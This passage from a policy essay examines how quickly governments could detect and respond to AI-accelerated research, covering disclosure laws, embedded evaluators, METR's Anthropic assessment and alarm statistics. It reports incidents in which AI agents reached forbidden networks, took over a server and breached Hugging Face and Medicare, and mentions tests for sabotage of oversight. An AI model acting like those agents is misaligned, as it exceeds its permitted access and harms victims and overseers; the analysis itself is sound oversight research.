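W may also depend on what companies and governments do in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. It notes that safeguards do not necessarily fail even if the changes come faster than the responses. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, or a developer may postpone deployment until a response is ready. A crude early measure could also allow time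 to prepare a better one.

The model's most serious omission is the harm from acting fast and wrongly. It counts every week before the response as a loss, including weeks in which officials check whether the alarm is false or find out that their remedy would backfire. Slowing AI development also does some harm even when the danger is real, because it delays benefits such as new medicines. And if early delays pile up, officials may end up deciding too quickly. IFP worries that leaders under public pressure would adopt ill-considered or even draconian measures, and gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive people of computing power for solving other problems.

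Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse a badly written rule to slow AI research at every company except one it favours. Legislators and courts need time to catch such a rule, and the model includes that time in the delay.

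## Recognition lag: evidence that stays inside companies

If AI research speeds up, people at the company where it happens will know first. Developers use new models in their own research before selling them, and they never release some models at all. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use the term "internal deployment" for a model that does useful work only for the organisation that built it.

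Once a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it even without the company's help, through customer complaints, researchers' tests and news stories. A model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence. It may also be able to do more than the version on sale, because companies often use internal models that comply with any request, and can let them read the company's code or start training runs. A government institute that tests every released model could still have an outdated view of what companies' models can do.

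### What the company can see

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several might reveal an acceleration early. One is the division of a company's computing power, since more of it goes into running models internally if they do more of the research. The capital share, meaning compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research, tends to rise when a company uses machines instead of hiring people. Researchers may also spend less time writing code and more time checking what models wrote. Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the pace of progress itself, because it is how much less compute a developer needs than a year earlier to reach the same score on a test.

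These figures come from the company's accounts, computing logs and staff surveys. Outsiders can estimate a few, such as the number of researchers, from public sources, but not the whole set. None of them is strong evidence on its own. The capital share, for example, also rises when a company buys chips for a bigger training run.

IFP listed what governments would need to know and concluded that companies have no legal duty to disclose the vast majority of it. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) think the growing automation of AI development is unlikely to catch developers off guard. If they are right, much of the recognition lag is the time it takes for what companies already know to reach ministers.

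### Where a warning can stop

Someone on a research team has to notice that AI progress is speeding up and tell the managers. The managers have to tell a regulator, and the regulator has to tell someone with the power to act. There is no record of a warning about an acceleration passing through all these steps. But in 2026 several warnings of another kind did, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems.

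The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier occasions when its staff saw part of the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching parts of the internet it wasn't allowed to reach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

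The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. By 20 July the investigation had led to OpenAI's own agents. The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

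OpenAI therefore identified its own agents nine days after the attack began, and about eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents misbehaving. The account of those eight weeks is mostly OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July. All three missed signals came before 7 July.

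The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from 18 June, the date in California when the agent got in).

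The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government announced the breach on 24 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

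| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | same day | at least 29 days |
| From then until the public (Hugging Face) or the prime minister's office (Medicare) knew about OpenAI's role | 1 day | 9 days |

Other developers' incidents also took months to become public. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They dated back to April, so the earliest had gone undisclosed for three to four months. Jose and Thomas also mention incidents involving Meta and Google's Gemini. The Gemini incident reportedly happened in May and Google confirmed it around 19 September, but these dates are less certain.

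A legal deadline would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach. If it recorded the breach on 12 August, the email would have gone out by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would remain, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

The company would probably notice an acceleration sooner, because its managers follow the pace of their own research closely. But outsiders would have less to go on. Hugging Face had a break-in to investigate and its own records to compare with OpenAI's. If one company's models start doing research twice as fast, nobody outside the company has yet lost anything to complain about. Outsiders may have to infer the speedup from the company's next few releases.

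The 2026 incidents are therefore a weak guide to how long a government would take to hear about an acceleration, and the real delay could be longer. Still, they give some sense of scale. Eighty-three days is about a sixth of the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for AI progress to become ten times faster, and almost a third of the nine months at the fast end of the range. A delay that long wouldn't ruin a response by itself, but it would leave less time for the other three lags.

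### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly cover internal use. The New York act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to comply with parts of the AI Act. Kwon and Casper compared these rules in January 2026.

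| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | For purely internal models, mainly a general description of the company's safety process |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Serious incidents, even if the company never releases the model |
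| What regulators don't routinely get | The evaluation data behind the summaries | The evaluation data behind the summaries | Detailed model reports, which are due only when a model goes on the market |

The two US acts leave a lot to the developer's judgment. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers also choose their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

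In Europe, the uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers models used only inside companies. The Act exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that a company using AI to speed up its commercial model development shouldn't qualify, and that most models in internal use would count as "on the market" once the company builds them into a working system. But key parts of this reading are untested, and a developer could contest it.

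More importantly for the recognition lag, the rules cover risks and incidents but don't require standard figures on the speed of research. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A developer could therefore file every report on time without mentioning that its research had become five times faster, though a conscientious one might mention the acceleration in its risk summary.

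Even the incident rules have large gaps. According to IFP, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. A speedup in AI progress that involves no break-in is even less likely to count as an incident.

Quarterly reports would also become less useful just when governments need them most. Most of the speed-up on the 17-month path happens in just over three months at the end. A regulator could read one summary at the start of this period and not get the next until the period was nearly over.

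Regulators also have no independent way to check the summaries, and they can't easily ask for more if they don't know what exists. For example, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. Its ban on deploying models without complying applies only when a model leaves the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law for years with a powerful internal model, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. The RAISE Act partly addresses this by making large developers register, but the register doesn't list their internal models.

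### Reporting the pace of research

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to supply the missing figures in standard reports, covering the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

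Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret. Competitors could learn from it, and a regulator could leak it, be hacked or have to release it under transparency laws. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues rate compute efficiency as low to moderate in sensitivity, but the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide averages or totals.

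Such aggregates would protect secrets but hide the event that governments most need to see. Suppose four developers make their algorithms twice as efficient in a year and a fifth makes them ten times as efficient. From the average of 3.6, a government could see that the industry as a whole is doing well, but not that one company has pulled far ahead. A regulator would need the figures for each company, even if it published only the average.

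IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable. It argues that frontier developers probably already know most of the industry-level technical facts, and that the public interest in knowing what individual companies are automating outweighs the commercial sensitivity. But it would let companies decide whether to publish these figures, and would require disclosure only for matters such as risk management and incidents.

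Voluntary reporting does produce some information. Companies like to advertise good results, and Anthropic's figures on its automated research are public because it chose to publish them. But according to the metrics paper, results showing AI systems outperforming teams of humans and AI could also make the public worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. A company may therefore stop publishing its figures when they become frightening. For detecting an acceleration, the case for compulsory reporting to the government seems stronger than IFP acknowledges, even if the public doesn't see everything.

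The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to this among the federal bills IFP describes. It would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would then learn that a model has this ability, though not necessarily how much faster the company's research is going. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal use and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

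### Evaluators inside the company

A government that doesn't want to rely on a company's summaries can send in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and research. Chan and colleagues compare them to the US inspectors who work at nuclear power plants and to federal bank supervisors. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models, to place staff inside frontier developers. These staff could follow major research projects and see how the companies use their internal models.

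People inside a company can miss a problem. OpenAI's own staff had access to the systems before the Hugging Face attack and didn't put the signals together, and an outside evaluator might have done no better. But an evaluator with the right to report directly to the government doesn't have to convince the company's managers first.

Evaluators also create a security risk, because a spy could recruit or hack anyone with access. An internal model that automates research would be especially valuable to steal. Letting evaluators examine sensitive material on the company's premises would partly address this risk, since the material would never go to a government server. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle confidential information, though copying their methods would require secure facilities and experts who can interpret what they see.

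Capture is harder to prevent. An evaluator who spends years in the same offices may come to share the company's view, or hope for a job there. A private evaluator also depends on the company for access and perhaps for payment. The Hugging Face review shows a mild form of this dependence, since OpenAI chose the seven days that METR and Redwood analysed, though this doesn't mean their analysis was biased. Governments can reduce the problem by rotating evaluators, paying them from public funds and giving them a legal right to choose what they examine. These measures don't remove the risk entirely, but a government without evaluators depends on the company even more.

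In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). These promises cannot shorten the recognition lag until the evaluators start work, and it is unclear whether any have. How much the lag shortens after that will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they can warn the government without the company's permission.

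### Employees and a duty to tell the government

Employees can also raise the alarm, if doing so won't lose them their jobs. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and to give monthly updates on the resulting investigations. But its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Kwon and Casper, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent. The researchers most likely to notice that models have taken over their work may not have that responsibility.

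SB 53 protects employees who report an activity they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. Faster research is legal, and people disagree about how dangerous it is, so a researcher who reports it can't be sure of protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for reports of dangers to public safety and national security, among other things. An employee with figures on the pace of research would still have to argue that the figures show such a danger.

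In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a public letter calling on the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP observes that the letter doesn't give specific justification for its claims, including that companies are close to full automation. A minister who read it would learn that many insiders are worried, but not what has changed at any particular company.

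Whistleblower protection probably works best alongside compulsory reports. A company is less likely to submit misleading figures if hundreds of its employees know the real ones and can safely contact the regulator. Employees are less reliable as the only source, because they may not notice a gradual change or may not realise that the government would want to know about it.

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or gets worse because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. To check that developers do this, governments could continuously evaluate internal models and interview or survey technical staff. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, government and civil society.

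The main weakness of this duty is its timing. Clymer and colleagues say it should be in place by the time AI agents can rapidly bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. An acceleration could be well under way by then. They also define an earlier threshold, at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They recommend better internal oversight and monitoring by that point, but don't call for a duty to tell the government. Requiring the first report at this earlier threshold would give officials more warning, but also more reports of accelerations that come to nothing.

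A duty to tell the home government also leaves other countries waiting. In the Medicare case, the warning would have gone to Washington, and Australia would have depended on US officials to pass it on.

Even a prompt report has to reach someone with the power to act. IFP recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. The Australian emails suggest why this matters, because the prime minister's office did not hear about OpenAI's message until nine days later, even though the case had a known victim and a confirmed culprit.

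## Recognition lag: evidence that supports more than one reading

Even if an evaluator inside a frontier developer could see every figure and phone a minister at any time, the recognition lag would last until the minister accepted that AI progress had sped up. Experts who look at the same figures disagree about whether it has.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, encountered this disagreement in July 2025 at a closed workshop with participants from frontier AI developers, government, universities and civil society. Among those with strong views, some expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not settle the dispute, so it may be hard to detect an intelligence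 explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### Why the same data fit rival models

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away the other's evidence. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the screen and expect engineers to improve it soon. If models took over more research tasks every month, the fast camp would see a self-reinforcing process, while the slow camp would think the models were using up the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and would then stall.

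Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go:

- **Explosion:** models automate more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** models automate the research, but it yields too little to keep the gains compounding.
- **Amdahl's law** (a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a process): the tasks that models can't do limit the overall pace.
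- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that models can't do yet.

A doubling in the speed of a company's research would be an early step towards a tenfold speedup in an explosion, but may be close to the peak in a fizzle. Under Amdahl's law, research doubles in speed if AI does half the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, and it stays at that speed until AI can do more. With an expanding pie, research could keep speeding up while people remain central to it. The four models differ mainly in what happens over the following year or two, and a government that waits to find out may use up its response window.

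As Anthropic's Claude models wrote more of its code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A sceptic can cite this as evidence that people limit the pace. But if Anthropic learns to automate review as well, removing that bottleneck would speed up the work again.

### What each measurement shows

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from an index it published in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people do the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model then rated them from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4,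 Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It did none of the work entirely on its own, but at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic's own models rate the work, so a newer Claude that gives higher ratings could raise the index even if the work hasn't changed.

The index also measures automation rather than speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower because people still have to supervise it.

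Experiments could measure the speed-up directly by having people do some tasks with AI and others without. METR (2026) tried this with software developers, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low, and finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It considers the results very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

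Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew of past gaps between how much AI seemed to help and how much it did. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, and METR (2026) judged that the report's conclusion on automated research lacked adequate support, partly because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

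Output is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this increase into several economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

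Even a perfect measure of researchers' productivity wouldn't show how fast AI is progressing, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold boost to productivity with its Mythos model and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a boost about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough, which would put the observed boost close to the threshold.

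Tests of the finished models avoid this conversion. The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one capabilities index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Since then the index has risen at a fairly steady rate. METR measures time horizons, meaning the length of task that models can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. These horizons have become too long for METR's current tasks, which it considers unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so this trend can't show whether progress is speeding up now.

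Chan and colleagues cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others, for the view that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably getting close. A company's research can therefore speed up a good deal before the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

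METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what access can achieve. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

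The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone fit a steady trend with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone with Epoch's public index and someone with Anthropic's internal scores could therefore both read their own data correctly and still disagree about the trend.

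Even with access, much remained uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

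METR also changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ended up seeing no evidence of any bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but isn't confident about this. Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data. Full access might have reduced the uncertainty, but METR writes that much of the evidence it did see had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it too.

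The cause is also uncertain. METR's figure of two includes every cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one. This is consistent with Anthropic's September system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), which found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

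A small difference in wording can matter when a policy has a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in a single year. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, thezvi reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

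Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. McCandlish argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That worry is reasonable, but a minister without access to the full report has to trust METR's judgement.

The assessment also suggests roughly how long recognition can take. METR dates the faster growth from October 2025, about 13 months before an independent group with access to internal data published an estimate. Some of this delay is hard to avoid because a change in a trend shows up only after several new models. Still, 13 months is long compared with the roughly year and a half in which Chan and colleagues say fully automated research could reach ten times today's pace. Officials may take even longer to accept the estimate.

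New evidence can change people's minds, despite CSET's pessimism. thezvi writes that METR's report led many people to expect faster progress, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Which metrics would help

The 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues would give a fuller picture, though each still needs some work.

| Metric | What it would show | What is still missing |
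|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | Tests of skills other than programming, such as choosing ideas |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | More trials, on more kinds of task |
| Planned attempts to get sabotage past human and automated checks | Whether the company would catch a model that undermines its research | Tests built around the company's own systems |
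| Misalignment tests | How closely models need watching | Realistic research settings |
| Compute efficiency | The pace of progress | Calculations from existing data, and perhaps extra tests |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps | Regular surveys with well-designed questions |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether models help set the direction | An agreed list of such decisions |
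| Researchers' use of time | Whether people do research or check AI's work | Tracking software that respects privacy |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether human checks keep up | A way to label and track AI's work |
| Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Whether models need closer oversight | A definition and a way to detect attempts |
| Researcher numbers and performance | Whether companies need fewer people, and whether AI widens the gaps between them | Collection of existing staff data |
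| Division of compute | Whether more goes to AI workers inside the company | A system for classifying use |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines replace labour | Calculation from existing accounts |
| List of AI's permissions | What models may do without approval | An agreed list of actions, kept up to date |

Companies often publish benchmark results, and many run misalignment tests. But Chan and colleagues think too little work goes into measuring how much research AI does inside companies and how automation affects human oversight. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research.

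Compute efficiency tracks the pace of progress directly, but most of the other metrics in the table measure how much research AI does or how well people oversee it. A government relying on those could miss an acceleration, because the pace can change a lot while they barely move. Under Amdahl's law, if models do their share of the work instantly, raising that share from 90% to 95% doubles the pace, as does raising it from zero to 50%. A regulator watching the automated share would see a rise of five percentage points in the first case and fifty in the second.

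Some metrics could move in the wrong direction. The number of researchers should fall once AI can do the whole job, but before that each researcher may become more valuable, because the remaining human tasks limit how fast the rest of the work can go. A company could therefore keep hiring right up until full automation.

Many of the metrics also record automation that has already happened. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, and Toner and colleagues order the tasks they should cover from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. Since data on these two tasks may appear only shortly before full automation, they suggest watching how quickly models progress through engineering and running experiments. They would also track the work that people do. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that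 AI can't do, this supports the expanding-pie model over the explosion. Few of the other indicators can provide such evidence.

### How much an alarm should change a minister's mind

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that an acceleration has begun, and she has an indicator that goes off in 80% of accelerations but also in 20% of ordinary periods. Out of 100 such periods, the indicator would go off in eight of the ten accelerations and 18 of the 90 ordinary periods. After an alarm, the chance that an acceleration has begun is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%.

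The calculation is quicker with odds. The minister starts with odds of 1 to 9, and an alarm multiplies them by 80/20, or 4. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 4 again, giving 16 to 9, or a 64% chance.

Two alarms are weaker evidence when they come from one developer's data than when they are independent. Anthropic's benchmark scores and its staff's impressions, for example, could both rise because of a single unusually good model. Suppose the second indicator repeats the first half the time and is independent otherwise. Both would then go off in 72% of accelerations and 12% of ordinary periods, so together they multiply the odds of an acceleration by 6 instead of 16. The minister would then put the probability of an acceleration at 40%. If the second indicator always repeats the first, it adds no information and her estimate stays at 31%.

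The same arithmetic shows why experts can disagree even when the data is good. Suppose the alarm is a sharp rise in the share of research that AI leads. One adviser thinks such a rise happens in 80% of accelerations and 20% of ordinary periods. Another thinks it happens in 80% of both, because companies will automate the easy tasks anyway. If both start with a 10% estimate that an acceleration is under way, the alarm raises the first adviser's estimate to 31% and leaves the second's at 10%. A second independent alarm of the same kind widens the gap, raising the first estimate to 64% while the other stays at 10%. To narrow the disagreement, the government needs an indicator that both advisers consider unlikely to go off in ordinary periods, and it would help to ask them how likely they think that is before the results come in.

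### False alarms, missed alarms and the case for waiting

With two independent indicators, the minister can act when either one signals an acceleration or wait until both do. Over 1,000 periods, 100 of them accelerations, the two rules would give these results.

| Rule | Accelerations caught | Accelerations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either goes off | 96 | 4 | 324 |
| Use only one indicator | 80 | 20 | 180 |
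| Act only if both go off | 64 | 36 | 36 |

The best rule for a government depends on how bad it would be to act on a false alarm compared with missing an acceleration. If the harms from these mistakes are F and M respectively, acting makes sense once the probability of an acceleration is above F/(F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 10%, and the minister should have acted before any alarm. If a miss is twice as bad, the threshold is 33%, so one alarm leaves the probability just too low, but two partly dependent alarms raise it enough. If both mistakes are equally bad, she needs a probability above 50%.

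Even if M is enormous, as people who worry about losing control of AI tend to think, that doesn't justify every measure at 10%, because F depends on the measure. Asking a developer for more data does little harm if the alarm is false. Halting its research for a year would do a lot, and people may not believe the government's next alarm.

Waiting can be a good choice if better evidence is coming. Suppose the minister's estimate is 31% after one alarm, and she will get an independent reading in three months. There is a 62% chance that the reading raises no alarm and her estimate falls back to 10%, and a 38% chance that it raises one and her estimate rises to 64%. More often than not, waiting would spare her a measure she no longer thought necessary. But if AI progress has doubled in speed, AI will advance as far in those three months as it would have in six at the old pace. If progress is four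 times as fast, it will advance as far as it would have in a year.

In the spring of 2026, Todd weighed several signs of an acceleration. One was a striking result on agentic tasks, but it was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that companies couldn't sustain. AI companies' revenue was growing faster, but mostly because of Anthropic. Compute prices may have been rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough for a large acceleration. A government that waited about half a year, until November, would have learned from METR that faster growth in training compute was not behind the speed-up at Anthropic, which is useful to know before restricting an industry.

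But the answer came because METR spent eleven weeks inside the company. The public time horizons could not have provided it, and the public models still fitted a steady trend. A government that waits without paying for new measurements or getting access to existing ones may know no more six months later.

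## Decision lag: political disagreement and the argument from the race with China

A minister who accepts that AI progress has sped up still has to choose a response and get enough other people to agree to it. The best test so far of whether politicians would hesitate even after a clear warning is the United States in the autumn of 2026, when people inside the AI companies raised the alarm in public and politicians had to answer them.

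This case is an imperfect test of decision lag. Most of the warnings were about humans losing control of AI, and METR didn't publish its estimate of an acceleration at Anthropic until 5 November. Some of the politicians who refused to act never believed the warnings, so part of the apparent decision lag was recognition lag.

### Washington from September to December

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Several current Anthropic employees backed him, and within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,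 argued in an essay that developers should raise their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours.

Republican leaders refused almost as quickly. On 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The next day, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm campaign, and its leaders planned to bring up only a narrow bill on data centres.

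The White House did act. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day, he signed a binding executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

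In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress meets on 3 January.

| Step | Date | Days after Coxon quit |
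|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | 29 September | 21 |
| Task force announced | 4 October | 26 |
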